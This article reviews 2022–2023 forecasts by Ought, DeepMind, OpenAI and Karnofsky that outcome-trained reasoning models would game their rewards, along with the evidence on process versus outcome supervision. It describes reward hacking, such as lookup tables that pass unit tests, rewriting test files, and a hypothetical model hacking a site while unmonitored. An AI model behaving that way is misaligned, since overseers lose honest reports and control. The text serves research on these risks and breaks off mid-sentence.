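# Forecasts by advocates of process supervision that outcome-trained reasoning models would game their rewards

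## Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

Outcome supervision and process supervision are two ways of giving a language model feedback while it learns to solve problems that take several steps. Outcome supervision bases feedback only on the final result, such as whether the answer to a sum is right. Process supervision gives feedback on each step, judged on its own merits rather than by the result it produced. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at the non-profit lab Ought, at DeepMind and at OpenAI argued for process supervision. They warned that models trained on outcomes would reach right answers by unsound reasoning and would eventually exploit whatever measured them. Many of the models that followed from late 2024 learned largely from outcomes, so the warnings can now be compared with what happened.

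A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. If it writes out intermediate steps before answering, the later steps can build on the earlier ones. These written steps are called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Anyone who grades the steps is grading this text, which may differ from the computation that produced it. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) cautioned in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that most of the reasoning happens inside the network.

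In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a question and a program or person gives the attempt a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, writes one attempt as a trajectory $\tau = (x, z_1, \dots, z_T, y)$, where $x$ is the question, the $z_t$ are the steps and $y$ is the final answer. An outcome reward depends only on $x$ and $y$, whereas a process reward depends on the steps $z_t$.

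### The two rewards on one fraction

For school mathematics, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, use about the simplest versions there are. With $\hat a$ for the model's answer and $a^*$ for the reference answer, and ignoring a small tolerance for rounding:

$$R_{\text{outcome}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat a = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{process}} = \frac{\text{correct steps}}{\text{total steps}}$$

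A reward that a program computes by an automatic check, like the outcome reward here, is a verifiable reward.

Suppose the question is to simplify 16/64, and a model writes:

1. The fraction is 16/64.
2. There is a 6 on the top and a 6 on the bottom, so cancel the sixes.
3. That leaves 1/4.

The answer is right and matches the reference, so an answer check gives the trace a reward of 1, the same as for a trace that divides top and bottom by 16. A step check flags step 2, because striking out shared digits is not a valid operation on fractions. How far the reward drops depends on how the steps are labelled. If the grader judges each step separately, step 3 may pass and the trace gets 2/3. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake and counted every step from there on as incorrect, which would give 1/3.

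Full pay matters because of what the training algorithm does with it. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes sampling 16 attempts at each question and giving attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

Suppose four of the 16 attempts at our fraction end in 1/4, and one of those four reached it by cancelling the sixes. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each of the four correct attempts gets a weight of about +1.7, and each of the twelve failures gets about −0.6. The weight applies to the whole attempt, so the update encourages the illegal cancellation as strongly as the sound division in the other three.

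This doesn't mean the model will end up cancelling digits. Leaving aside trivial cases such as shared final zeros, the trick works on only four proper fractions with a two-digit numerator and denominator: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. It turns 16/62 into 1/2, but the right answer is 8/31. Over a large set of fractions, the answer check would almost never reward the trick, so training would eliminate it.

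So the damage depends on how often bad reasoning leads to a right answer, and that varies widely between kinds of question. Suppose a model reasons soundly to the right answer on half its questions and guesses on the rest. With five options per question, a fifth of its guesses are right, so its accuracy is 60% and one in six of its right answers is a guess. With true-or-false questions, that share is one in three. If the answer can be any whole number, the share is close to zero. Uesato and colleagues measure this quantity as trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose reasoning trace contains at least one wrong step.

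### Learned judges

Checking an answer requires a reference answer, and checking a step requires a person or a worked solution to compare it with. Researchers have therefore also trained models to do the checking. To make an outcome reward model (ORM), they sample many solutions, usually mark each one right or wrong by its final answer, and train a model to predict the mark. To make a process reward model (PRM), they collect labels for individual steps and train a model to predict whether each step is correct.

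A PRM scores each step, so scoring a whole solution requires combining the scores. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiply the probabilities. If the three steps above got 0.99, 0.05 and 0.9, the solution would score about 0.04. A model gains nothing by padding its solution under this method. If the score were the share of correct steps, a model that had made one mistake could raise its score by adding a dozen true but trivial steps. Palandye and colleagues, who use the share, discourage this by penalising any trace more than one and a half times as long as the reference solution.

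An ORM is different from an answer check, although some writers use the term for both. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, treats exact-match checking as the form an ORM takes in maths and code. The answer check has the reference answer, whereas an ORM in use has only the problem and the proposed solution, and has to estimate from those whether the answer is right. It could do that by solving the problem itself. It could also detect the kinds of step that tend to precede wrong answers, in which case it is judging steps even though nobody labelled any for it. An ORM might well give the 16/64 trace a low score, since most of the digit-cancelling in its training data would have led to wrong answers, but the answer check would give it full reward.

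Uesato and colleagues saw something like this on grade-school maths. Their outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with final-answer labels, which it was trained on, only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer, and they warn that the effect may be specific to maths.

The term "PRM" is also used inconsistently. Advocates of process supervision use it for a model that estimates whether the steps are correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* defines a PRM's step score as the probability that the solution so far leads to a correct final answer, which is the quantity that DeepMind's ORM estimated after each step. Scoring steps this way is a form of outcome supervision, because the score depends on the final answer rather than on whether the step is correct.

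Either kind of judge is a trained model, so it has errors that another model can learn to exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) makes this point against PRMs and adds that outcome rewards are difficult to hack as long as the verifier is trustworthy.

### Two things that "gaming" covers

Reward hacking, or gaming, means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. People use these terms for two different kinds of events.

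One is the false positive, a solution with the right final answer and unsound reasoning, such as the digit-cancelling trace. The answer check works correctly here, since 16/64 does equal 1/4. The model can produce such a trace by chance, without any information about the check, and training then reinforces it because the answer is correct.

The other is exploitation of the grader, where the model earns reward by defeating the check. The clearest cases come from programming, where a common reward is the share of test cases that a program passes. Suppose the task is to write a function that simplifies fractions, and the tests try it on 16/64 and 19/95. A program that does no arithmetic and only looks up those two answers in a table passes both tests and earns full reward. Bista notes that incomplete tests leave this kind of reward open to gaming. A model with access to the files might go further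 and rewrite the tests so that anything passes. This is tampering, a form of reward hacking that corrupts the mechanism producing the feedback. Tampering can also happen without access to files, as when Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant, rewarded for user satisfaction, that steers its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

The two problems need different fixes. More test cases would catch the lookup table, but somebody has to read the steps to catch the cancelled sixes, because the answer check is already perfect. The predictions are also separate. A model could write shoddy rationales for years without exploiting a grader, and a model whose algebra is always correct could still write special cases for its unit tests. A later model rewriting a test file therefore doesn't confirm a 2022 forecast of false positives, and a low rate of false positives in maths doesn't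 refute a forecast that models would exploit their graders.

### The evidence in early 2022

DeepMind and OpenAI cited the same two papers from the first half of 2022 for the claim that training on right answers leads to wrong reasoning.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model. They showed it a handful of worked examples and had it write a rationale and an answer for every question in a training set. They kept the rationales that ended in the right answer, trained the original model on those, and repeated the process with the improved model. Where the model had failed, they gave it the right answer as a hint and asked for a rationale leading to it. This is nearly pure outcome supervision. They write the reward as an indicator function that equals 1 if the answer matches and 0 if it doesn't. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday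 questions with five options each, accuracy rose from 36.6% with prompting alone to 72.5%.

An appendix collects faulty rationales, all attached to correct answers. For a question about what a small dog is likely to be barking up after a squirrel has run home, the rationale is that squirrels are not small dogs, and the answer is "tree". Several others only restate the question. In a different kind of example, Billy is waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The rationale supports the airport, but the model gives the hinted answer, the train station. The model had apparently learned that hints were always right, which is closer to exploiting the filter than to passing it by luck.

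The appendix shows that such rationales occur but gives no counts. Another result in the paper indicates that selecting on answers improved the rationales on the whole. Zelikman and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rank rationales for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training, and the crowdworkers were 30% more likely to prefer those from the trained model.

The paper also explains that the method should fail where wrong reasoning often reaches the right answer. In arithmetic, wrong working was extremely likely to give a wrong sum, but on CommonsenseQA a random guess succeeds about 20% of the time and a crude heuristic about 30%. When Zelikman and colleagues made the model's sampling more random, more right answers came with wrong reasoning, and after training on these the arithmetic workings gradually became meaningless. They left open the problem of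 how to filter out bad reasoning in settings where guessing often succeeds. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) reports a later test in one such setting, a logic benchmark, where training the 13-billion-parameter model LLaMA on every rationale that reached the right answer brought no meaningful improvement.

The second paper is weaker support than its citations suggest. In *Selection-Inference*, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) write that reasoning traces are often wrong when the final answer is right. They cite examples in the appendices of *STaR* and of an earlier paper on chain-of-thought prompting, but the models in the earlier paper were not trained on right answers. As a remedy, Creswell and colleagues propose a system in which one module picks facts from the problem and another, which never sees the question, draws a single inference from them. The model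 can therefore reach its answer only through the written steps.

Lightman and colleagues cite two papers for their statement that outcome-trained models "regularly use incorrect reasoning to reach the correct final answer". The only evidence those papers offer about outcome *training* is one appendix of examples, and neither paper's measurements support the word "regularly". Uesato and colleagues wrote only that such models can do this, and then measured how often they do.

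### Order of events

Ought made its forecast 29 months before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to write long reasoning traces before answering.

- **April 2022.** Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) forecasts that outcome-based AI will eventually have an incentive to game its evaluations. This is gaming in the sense of exploiting the grader.
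- **November 2022.** Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compare the two kinds of supervision on grade-school maths. They measure false positives and raise tampering as a separate, longer-term worry.
- **May 2023.** Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI argue that process supervision is both safer and better at picking out correct solutions.
- **September 2024.** OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduces o1, the product of large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. OpenAI did not disclose how it computed the reward, so o1 is an uncertain test of any forecast about outcome supervision.
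- **January 2025.** DeepSeek publishes R1 and a sister model, R1-Zero. For R1-Zero the company rewarded correct final answers and correct formatting, and placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the AIME, went from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Here the recipe is public, and it is outcome supervision almost exactly as the advocates had described it.

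## Ought's 2022 forecast that outcome-trained systems would game their measures

The April 2022 forecast appears in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay in which Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun explain how their lab wanted to build AI. They ran no experiment. They say the essay contains almost no new ideas, and they credit most of what is new to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Jonathan Uesato. Uesato was also the first author of the paper on maths and tampering that DeepMind published seven months later, so the agreement between Ought and DeepMind is weaker evidence than it would be if the two groups had reached the view separately.

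### Splitting a task into pieces that people can check

Stuhlmüller and Byun place AI systems on a spectrum from outcome-based to process-based. Designers at the outcome-based end adjust all the parts of a system together to improve a final result, while those at the process-based end split the task into pieces that people understand, and supervise each piece directly.

Stuhlmüller and Byun count DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero as outcome-based, even though it has separate parts. One network represents the position, one predicts what a move leads to and one evaluates positions. But training adjusts all three together to win games, so the "prediction" network need not contain anything a person would recognise as a prediction.

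Their main example of a process is a literature review. Someone wondering whether to take iron supplements first specifies what kind of iron and what benefit they have in mind. They search for papers, then assess whether each study covers similar people, whether it is a randomised trial and how likely it is to be biased. They discard the studies that fail and summarise the rest. If none are left, they broaden the question and search again. Another person can check each step without knowing whether the supplements worked.

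A search engine could be built either way. In the outcome-based version, a neural network matches documents to queries, and developers tune it until users rate the results highly. In the process-based version, developers break "Is this result trustworthy?" into smaller questions, such as whether the writer is an expert in the field, and train a model on each. In a version between the two, developers keep the smaller questions but use user ratings to set how much each one counts. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected most practical systems to fall somewhere in between.

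Ought's proposal demands more than marking the steps of a solution written by one model. Ought wanted the steps to be separate tasks with separate supervision, and as little computation as possible hidden inside each one. Some would always remain hidden, because training sets a neural network's weights to whatever makes the whole network perform well. The hard part is breaking a years-long task into short tasks that each make sense alone, which Ought calls factored cognition. Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that AI systems would eventually do the splitting too.

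### Why the measures would fail

The alignment argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can write down long-term objectives such as "don't cause side effects that we would dislike if we understood them".
2. Developers therefore train on proxies, which don't fully distinguish what is good from what seems good.
3. As systems get smarter, more effort goes into scoring well on the proxies, until eventually all the optimisation in the world does.
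4. If compromising sensors, corrupting institutions or some other bad action is an easier way to score well, it will eventually happen.

The first premise is convincing for policy advice but much less so for arithmetic, where a reference answer of 1/4 fully specifies the correct answer. Programming lies in between, because tests capture part of what the user wants and adding tests captures more of it.

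Ivan Vendrov raised a related objection in the comments beneath the essay. Vendrov thought the failures of a system optimised for a known outcome in a known environment would probably be easier to predict than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. An adversary could break either one, but inputs that break the learned system are probably easier to generate automatically, and so to guard against. Vendrov concluded that limited human supervision might be better used to specify outcomes. Nobody in the thread answered this. The advice is good for unit tests but less helpful for a thirty-year forecast, because even a well-specified outcome would take thirty years to observe.

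The second premise also applies to process supervision. A person who approves a step can only see whether it seems good. In Ought's sketch of a process-based business adviser, the system imitates decisions that look good to a supervisor in advance. Ought's argument therefore also depends on people judging short steps more reliably than long-run results. That is plausible for a step such as "Is this a randomised trial?" but less so for one that requires expert judgement, although Ought would give the supervisor AI tools to help.

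The third premise conflates producing high-scoring behaviour with seeking high scores. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, but the model might only be repeating what worked. Stuhlmüller and Byun write that outcome-based AI will eventually be "incentivized" to game its evaluations, which could mean either. Their argument may not need the model to seek high scores, since training can make an exploit more common even if the model first found it by accident. The claim about all the optimisation in the world also assumes that outcome-based systems win out, which Stuhlmüller and Byun call an open question elsewhere in the essay.

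The fourth premise depends on the word "easier", which a toy calculation can make more exact. Suppose a coding model attempts some hard problems. Its honest attempts pass the tests 10% of the time. Editing the test file works 90% of the time, and the model tries that on one attempt in a hundred. The developers keep the attempts that pass, train the model to reproduce the same mix, and repeat. If $q_n$ is the share of attempts that use the trick in round $n$, $s$ is the trick's success rate and $p$ is the honest success rate, then

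$$\frac{q_{n+1}}{1-q_{n+1}} = \frac{s}{p}\cdot\frac{q_n}{1-q_n}.$$

Here $s/p = 9$, and the share of attempts that use the trick rises from 1% to 8%, then 45%, then 88%. The share would stay at 1% if honest attempts also passed 90% of the time, and at zero if the model never tried the trick. A monitor that caught half the successful edits would reduce $s/p$ to 4.5, which would slow the spread but not stop it.

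Real training is more complicated, partly because honest attempts also improve. But the calculation shows that "eventually" depends on the exploit receiving more reward than honest work and on the model trying it at least occasionally. A more capable model is more likely to come up with exploits, but it also succeeds honestly at more tasks, so the danger should be greatest on tasks near the limit of its ability.

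### How much the forecast commits to

Ought doesn't forecast when AI systems would start gaming their measures, or how often they would do it. Stuhlmüller and Byun write that alignment was a much less prominent issue in 2022 because AI systems weren't yet good at gaming metrics. They expected a transition to an economy run largely by AI, which they thought could take two decades or five, and they were concerned about AI takeover. They make no prediction about maths problems, or about right answers reached by unsound reasoning.

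They had made the same point more briefly a month earlier in Ought's *What Elicit looks like* (2022), which warns that as AI becomes more powerful, systems trained end to end have an incentive to game their reward metrics. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, January 2023), which Stuhlmüller and Byun co-wrote, is more cautious. It says that outcome feedback "may" create incentives to deceive or manipulate users by exploiting gaps in the feedback, and that in extreme cases a model could behave well during training and defect once in use. It also raises a worry closer to false positives, that a model optimised for favourable evaluations might produce forecasts that look systematic but are worse in ways that are hard to measure.

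Evidence from 2024 to 2026 can bear on the mechanism Ought described, even though it can't settle the full forecast. Ought wrote "eventually", so a year without incidents can't refute it, and one model caught editing a test file does little to confirm a forecast of AI takeover. If Ought was right about the mechanism, exploits should turn up where honest success is hard and checks are weak, and they should become more common as models get better at finding them. If very capable outcome-trained models routinely left easy exploits alone, that would count against Ought.

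### The pull towards outcomes

One of Ought's more easily checked claims is that process supervision matters most where outcomes are unavailable or very hard to obtain, as in long-range forecasting, policy and alignment research. Without it, Stuhlmüller and Byun expected AI to improve faster at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos, persuading them in short conversations or designing toxic molecules. School maths is a poor test of this claim because checking an answer takes almost no effort.

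Stuhlmüller and Byun also expected strong pressure to optimise most digital systems end to end. A team might start by breaking a system into sensible components, track one overall metric, and then adjust every component to raise it. The metric would improve, but soon nobody could interpret the components separately. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems had already replaced more structured ones. They also thought that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcomes, and preferred it even where it worked worse.

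In 2022 Ought called the contest between process supervision and outcome-based training "up in the air". Nine months later Reppert and colleagues at Ought expected that outcome-based training "will eventually crush process supervision performance-wise" without scalable infrastructure for the latter.

Stuhlmüller and Byun hoped that an advanced process-based system might resist this pressure and stay process-based. One part of the system would propose a change and give reasons for it. Another would review the proposal and reject it if it raised some metric but made a component's role less clear. They admitted that this was weaker than the pull towards outcomes.

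Vendrov agreed that such a reviewer would work, but asked why the people maintaining the system would add one when they would be under strong pressure to improve the outcome metric. Another commenter replied that a system optimised only for outcomes on its training data may misbehave in unfamiliar conditions, which would worry its maintainers even if they ignored the risk to humanity. That gives them some reason to care about process, but they could also respond by training and testing on more varied data, so Vendrov's objection mostly still holds.

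Vendrov thought economic incentives gave process-based systems a better chance. The maker of a robot arm could reuse a general-purpose vision network and a general-purpose action network instead of training one network for the whole job, and many customers would share the training costs. A reader of Ought's shorter summary of its case, posted on a different forum, commented that human brains also process information and seem to be mostly outcome-based and fairly inscrutable.

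Still, Stuhlmüller and Byun expected that developers could change course. They thought that if early advanced systems caused trouble, it would likely be clear that supervising process was better. If process-based methods were good enough by then, people would "likely switch" for the most important and high-stakes uses. This is in tension with their claim that outcome-based systems are especially hard to move away from once established. The condition about readiness also makes the forecast harder to disprove, because if the trouble came and nobody switched, Ought could answer that the methods weren't ready.

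### Elicit

Ought was trying to get them ready with Elicit, its research assistant. According to Ought's *The Plan for Elicit* (2022), the tool split a literature review into about ten subtasks, including ranking papers, extracting details such as the sample population, and finding later papers that criticised a study's methods. More than 1,500 people used it each month.

Splitting the work into subtasks didn't prevent fabrication, even in one subtask that was short and easy to check. For that subtask, a neural network, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, received the abstract of a paper and had to write one sentence answering the user's question. It sometimes made things up, even though it had all the information it needed. Further training made the sentences more relevant but at first made the fabrication worse. Ought then reduced the fabrication with better training data, but didn't eliminate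 it.

Reppert and colleagues describe how Ought improved such pipelines. A developer starts with a crude decomposition and runs it on papers for which the right answers are known. When a result is wrong, the developer opens a record of every model call, finds the step that failed, and splits or rewrites it before repeating the process.

| Task | Starting pipeline | Refined pipeline | Test items |
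|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a medical trial used a placebo | 71% | 98% | 48 |
| Describe the placebo | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| Report how well participants followed the treatment | 53% | 70% | 135 |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% | 100 |

For the first task, Reppert and colleagues combined two approaches. One imitated their own reasoning by having the model list the groups in the trial, describe each, and decide whether any received a placebo. The other asked the model about every paragraph separately and pooled the answers. Almost all of the improvement came from the second approach. Under the first, whenever the model found a likely placebo group, it also found that participants might be able to tell which group they were in, and it ended up calling the case unclear. The developers could see this because they had a record of each step, which is the benefit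 Ought had promised. But a simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the same task, though only 10% on the harder task of describing the placebo.

These are improvements over simpler pipelines, but Reppert and colleagues didn't compare their pipelines with a model trained end to end on outcomes, so the results don't show that process supervision could compete with one. The developers also had the right answers throughout and kept revising until accuracy rose. A person made each change and could explain it, but the developers chose which changes to keep partly by their outcomes, which puts the work somewhere between process and outcome supervision on Ought's own spectrum. The case study also leaves out tasks where nobody has the answers, which is where Ought thought process supervision mattered most.

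Stuhlmüller and Byun have stuck with process supervision. In June 2026 they discussed its use at Elicit on *Radically Better Reasoning*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The show notes describe frontier models as growing more powerful but less transparent.

### Karnofsky's version

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the term "process-based" for something different in August 2022. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky (2022) imagines a company about a year away from AI that could transform the world. The company trains its models on human feedback across many kinds of tasks. One danger is that a model writing code corrupts its development environment so that the code appears to perform better than it did. If nobody notices, the model's score rises and training reinforces the search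 for exploits that supervisors miss. Karnofsky says only that a model "might" do this, but his example is much more specific than anything in Ought's essay.

One of the company's options is to ask the model for a plan and base the reward on whether the plan makes sense to humans, regardless of what happens when somebody carries it out. A model could still earn reward by misleading the person who reads the plan, but it would gain nothing from secretly interfering with the world to make the plan appear to succeed. Karnofsky lists this among "limited" systems, which are less useful than the most capable ones but also less dangerous.

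The model can still act on its plans. In *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, Karnofsky describes a cycle in which the model thinks about what to do next, does it, and repeats. Occasionally, auditors pick a random step and have the model generate some alternatives. They rate these by how good they seem, "without knowing how they will turn out". Training uses only these ratings.

In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), written after a long exchange with Karnofsky, Steven Byrnes worked through what this allows. A model could brainstorm for five hours, with nobody able to see its reasoning, and then propose sending an email. The auditors would rate the email before anyone sent it, and the training update would apply only to those five hours, not to any earlier steps, whose consequences had already occurred.

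This works only if the model can't affect the world while it is thinking. Byrnes imagines asking a model with unmonitored internet access to design a cheaper laser sensor for cars. The model hacks into a website to read a paywalled textbook, which helps it propose a better first step. The auditors see only the proposal, so when they reward it they also reward the hacking. Karnofsky answered that it would be enough to restrict the model while it generates the alternatives for an audit.

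Ought wanted to limit the reasoning that nobody can see, whereas Karnofsky would allow hours of it and requires no method for reading it. He instead restricts the feedback, which must never depend on real-world consequences. He also claims a smaller benefit. Training would avoid reinforcing dangerous behaviour, though at worst it would teach the model to do things that look better than they are. Byrnes doubted that this would be enough to make a system safe, or that a system trained this way could do much.

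The two versions differ on some of the training that came later. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for right answers in maths, which is the kind of training Ought opposed. Karnofsky's main worry hardly arises there, because writing out a maths solution has no consequences outside the text. Both versions count against training on programming exercises, because developers run the model's code and reward what happens.

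## DeepMind's 2022 comparison on grade-school maths

Ought had argued for process supervision without testing it against outcome supervision. Seven months later, Uesato and colleagues compared the two on school word problems. They found that training on answers alone produced about as many right answers as training on human solutions, but more of those answers rested on faulty reasoning. Some of their other results make it hard to build a general case against outcome supervision from this finding. They also argue that process supervision removes an incentive to tamper with feedback, and they forecast that outcomes would match the quality of the reasoning less closely outside maths.

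### How the experiment worked

The problems came from GSM8K, a public collection of word problems with human-written solutions. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can mark it. Uesato and colleagues trained on about 7,100 problems, tested on another 1,319, and started every run from the same 70-billion-parameter language model.

The most process-based method in the comparison was imitation, in which the model learned to reproduce the human solutions. The most outcome-based method came from *STaR*. The model was given five worked examples, the only human solutions it saw, then wrote 96 solutions to every training problem and trained on those that ended in the right answer. The researchers ran five rounds of this and kept the best model.

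Imitation is an unusual form of process supervision because nobody judges the model's own steps. It also teaches the model to write like people, which could make its solutions look better to a human grader even if the reasoning is no sounder.

For each test problem the model again wrote 96 solutions. Without a reward model, the system picked a random solution from those with the most common final answer. With a reward model, it weighted each solution's vote for its final answer by the solution's score, which was its estimated chance of being correct. Suppose 50 solutions give the answer 12, with an average score of 0.3, and 40 give 14, with an average of 0.6. The plain vote picks 12, but the weighted vote picks 14, by 24 to 15. The system then shows the highest-scoring solution that gives 14.

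The researchers trained the ORM on 96 solutions per problem, each labelled by whether its final answer was correct. They trained the PRM on human labels for only 1,560 solutions, or about 9,900 steps. Because this was so little data, they started the PRM from the ORM's weights, so its training also included outcome labels.

To measure trace error for each of ten trained models, DeepMind's researchers took 200 problems that the model had answered correctly and had two people check each solution for a major mistake. A major mistake was a step that contained a false statement, or one that the model would have to undo to reach a correct solution.

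### Similar scores, different reasoning

With plain voting, the outcome-trained model got 23.5% of the answers wrong and the imitation model got 22.3% wrong. Trace error was 19.8% for the outcome-trained model and 11.4% for the imitation model. Trace error counts only correctly answered problems, so the share of all problems that were false positives is

$$\text{outcome: } 0.765 \times 0.198 \approx 0.15 \qquad\qquad \text{imitation: } 0.777 \times 0.114 \approx 0.09.$$

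Judged by their answers alone, the two models differed by about one percentage point. When a solution also had to be free of flagged steps, the outcome-trained model succeeded on 61% of problems and the imitation model on 69%.

The annotators often disagreed, though. The figure of 19.8% is an average. Both annotators found a mistake in 7.9% of the outcome-trained model's solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%. For the imitation model, the figures are 4.8% and 18.0%. If a mistake counts only when both annotators found it, the gap between the models is 3.1 points, with a standard error of about 2.4 (treating the two sets of 200 problems as independent samples), so it could easily be chance. If a mistake counts when either annotator found it, the gap is 13.7 points, more than three standard errors. Most of the difference between the models therefore comes from solutions on which the annotators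 disagreed.

Overall, the annotators agreed on 87% of solutions, but two people who each flagged one solution in nine at random would agree on about 80%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.34. It was 0.915 when annotators located the first mistake in training-set solutions, many of which had wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues explain that mistakes are usually clear-cut in solutions with wrong answers but can be subtle in solutions with right ones.

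DeepMind's main example, which the researchers admit is "lemon-picked", is a question about how many face masks a man called Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The outcome-trained model correctly works out that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then writes that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day", that "there are 2 days in a day", and that 6 × 2 = 12.

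The answer and both multiplications are right, but the English is nonsense, so a pupil would learn nothing from this explanation. It is a milder failure than cancelling the sixes in 16/64, where the operation is invalid.

The paper also prints five randomly chosen trace errors from this model, and they vary a lot. In one, the model writes that a class with 30 boys has 3 boys, repeats a sentence about the number of girls many times, and still arrives at the right total. In another, it confuses litres per foot with litres per ten feet. In a third, the annotator seems to have objected to a blank step, and the researchers say they would have passed the solution themselves.

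DeepMind did not measure the 70-billion-parameter model's trace error before training it on answers. The nearest figure is 14.0% for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that was given worked examples only in its prompt. This gap matters for the forecasts because the comparison shows only that outcome training left more faulty reasoning than imitation did, not that it made the model's reasoning worse than before.

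### Runs that began from human solutions

Some of the other runs combined the two methods by starting with imitation and then training on answers or on a reward model's scores. The ranges in the last column again run from mistakes that both annotators saw to mistakes that at least one saw.

| Training | How the system picked a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
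| Imitation, then answers | Vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
| Imitation | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Imitation, then answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| ORM scores only | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
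| Imitation, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Comparing the second and third rows gives the closest test of whether outcome training makes fairly sound reasoning worse. Training the imitation model on answers cut its final-answer error from 22.3% to 20.2%. Its trace error rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, but that change was not statistically significant.

Uesato and colleagues write that all the models they trained directly on final answers had high trace error, the best being 12.4%. Their own table contains a counterexample. The model that imitated human solutions first and then trained on answers had a trace error of 3.7% when an ORM picked its solutions, which is as good as the process-based runs. The statement is true only of models that had no human solutions to start from. (The ORM in the 3.7% run had a head start too, because the researchers built it from the imitation model.)

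Without human solutions, low trace error came from training on the ORM's scores, which reduced it from 12.4% to 5.5% without any human labels on steps. Some of this improvement may come from stricter selection, because the answers-only run trained on every solution that reached the right answer, while the ORM run trained only on the best-scoring solution of 96. The improvement also disappears if a mistake counts only when both annotators saw it. The rates are then 2.1% for answers only and 2.6% for the ORM run, or four or five solutions out of 200 in each case.

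Sound reasoning may be useful even to someone who only wants answers. When the system could decline the 30% of questions where its confidence was lowest, the imitation model's final-answer error fell about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%, with the PRM doing the scoring. For the outcome-trained model, it fell only about threefold. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a reward model is better at identifying trustworthy answers when the steps are more reliable, but they didn't test this. On harder problems from another dataset, the type of supervision did not noticeably affect the number of right answers.

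### A judge trained on answers that checked steps

Replacing the answer check with ORM scores in training improved both the answers and the reasoning. This is surprising because an ORM only estimates whether the final answer is right, while the check determines it directly, so the change should have made training worse.

The likely explanation is that the ORM's predictions agreed more with human step labels (85%) than with its own training labels (77%). Part of that difference could be an artefact of the training data, where every step of a solution has the same label, based on how the solution ended. If a solution starts well and goes wrong at step four, its first step is still labelled "incorrect". An ORM scoring only the first step has no information about step four, so it will probably rate the first step highly, which matches the human label but not the training label.

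Uesato and colleagues therefore also compared the labels on the last step alone, where this can't happen, and found the same pattern. On that step, the two sets of labels differ only for solutions with the right answer but bad reasoning, so the ORM must have been giving many of these low scores. Letting the ORM pick among the imitation model's solutions also cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Since trace error counts only solutions with right answers, the ORM must have been responding to something other than the answer.

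The outcome labels were good enough to train a judge of reasoning. One right answer gives little information about the steps behind it, but over hundreds of thousands of solutions, a model can learn which kinds of step tend to precede wrong answers. This weakens the simple argument that outcomes carry no information about the steps. Using the answer check directly as the reward left trace error high. DeepSeek later used the answer check this way to train R1-Zero, so that training looks more like the answers-only run than the ORM run.

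Nearly four years later, in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave a model a maths problem with a proposed solution. The model wrote out its reasoning, labelled each step of the solution right or wrong, and gave a verdict on the final answer. It earned a reward of 1 if the verdict was correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels.

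Training on 3,200 solutions marked only right or wrong still improved the step labels. The test was ProcessBench, where a judge has to find the first wrong step in a maths solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score balances performance on flawed and flawless solutions. One 4-billion-parameter model rose from 63.8 to 77.7, and a version built for long reasoning rose from 60.3 to 85.2, higher than any of the purpose-trained process reward models in the comparison.

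Fan and colleagues explain the result with an inequality from information theory:

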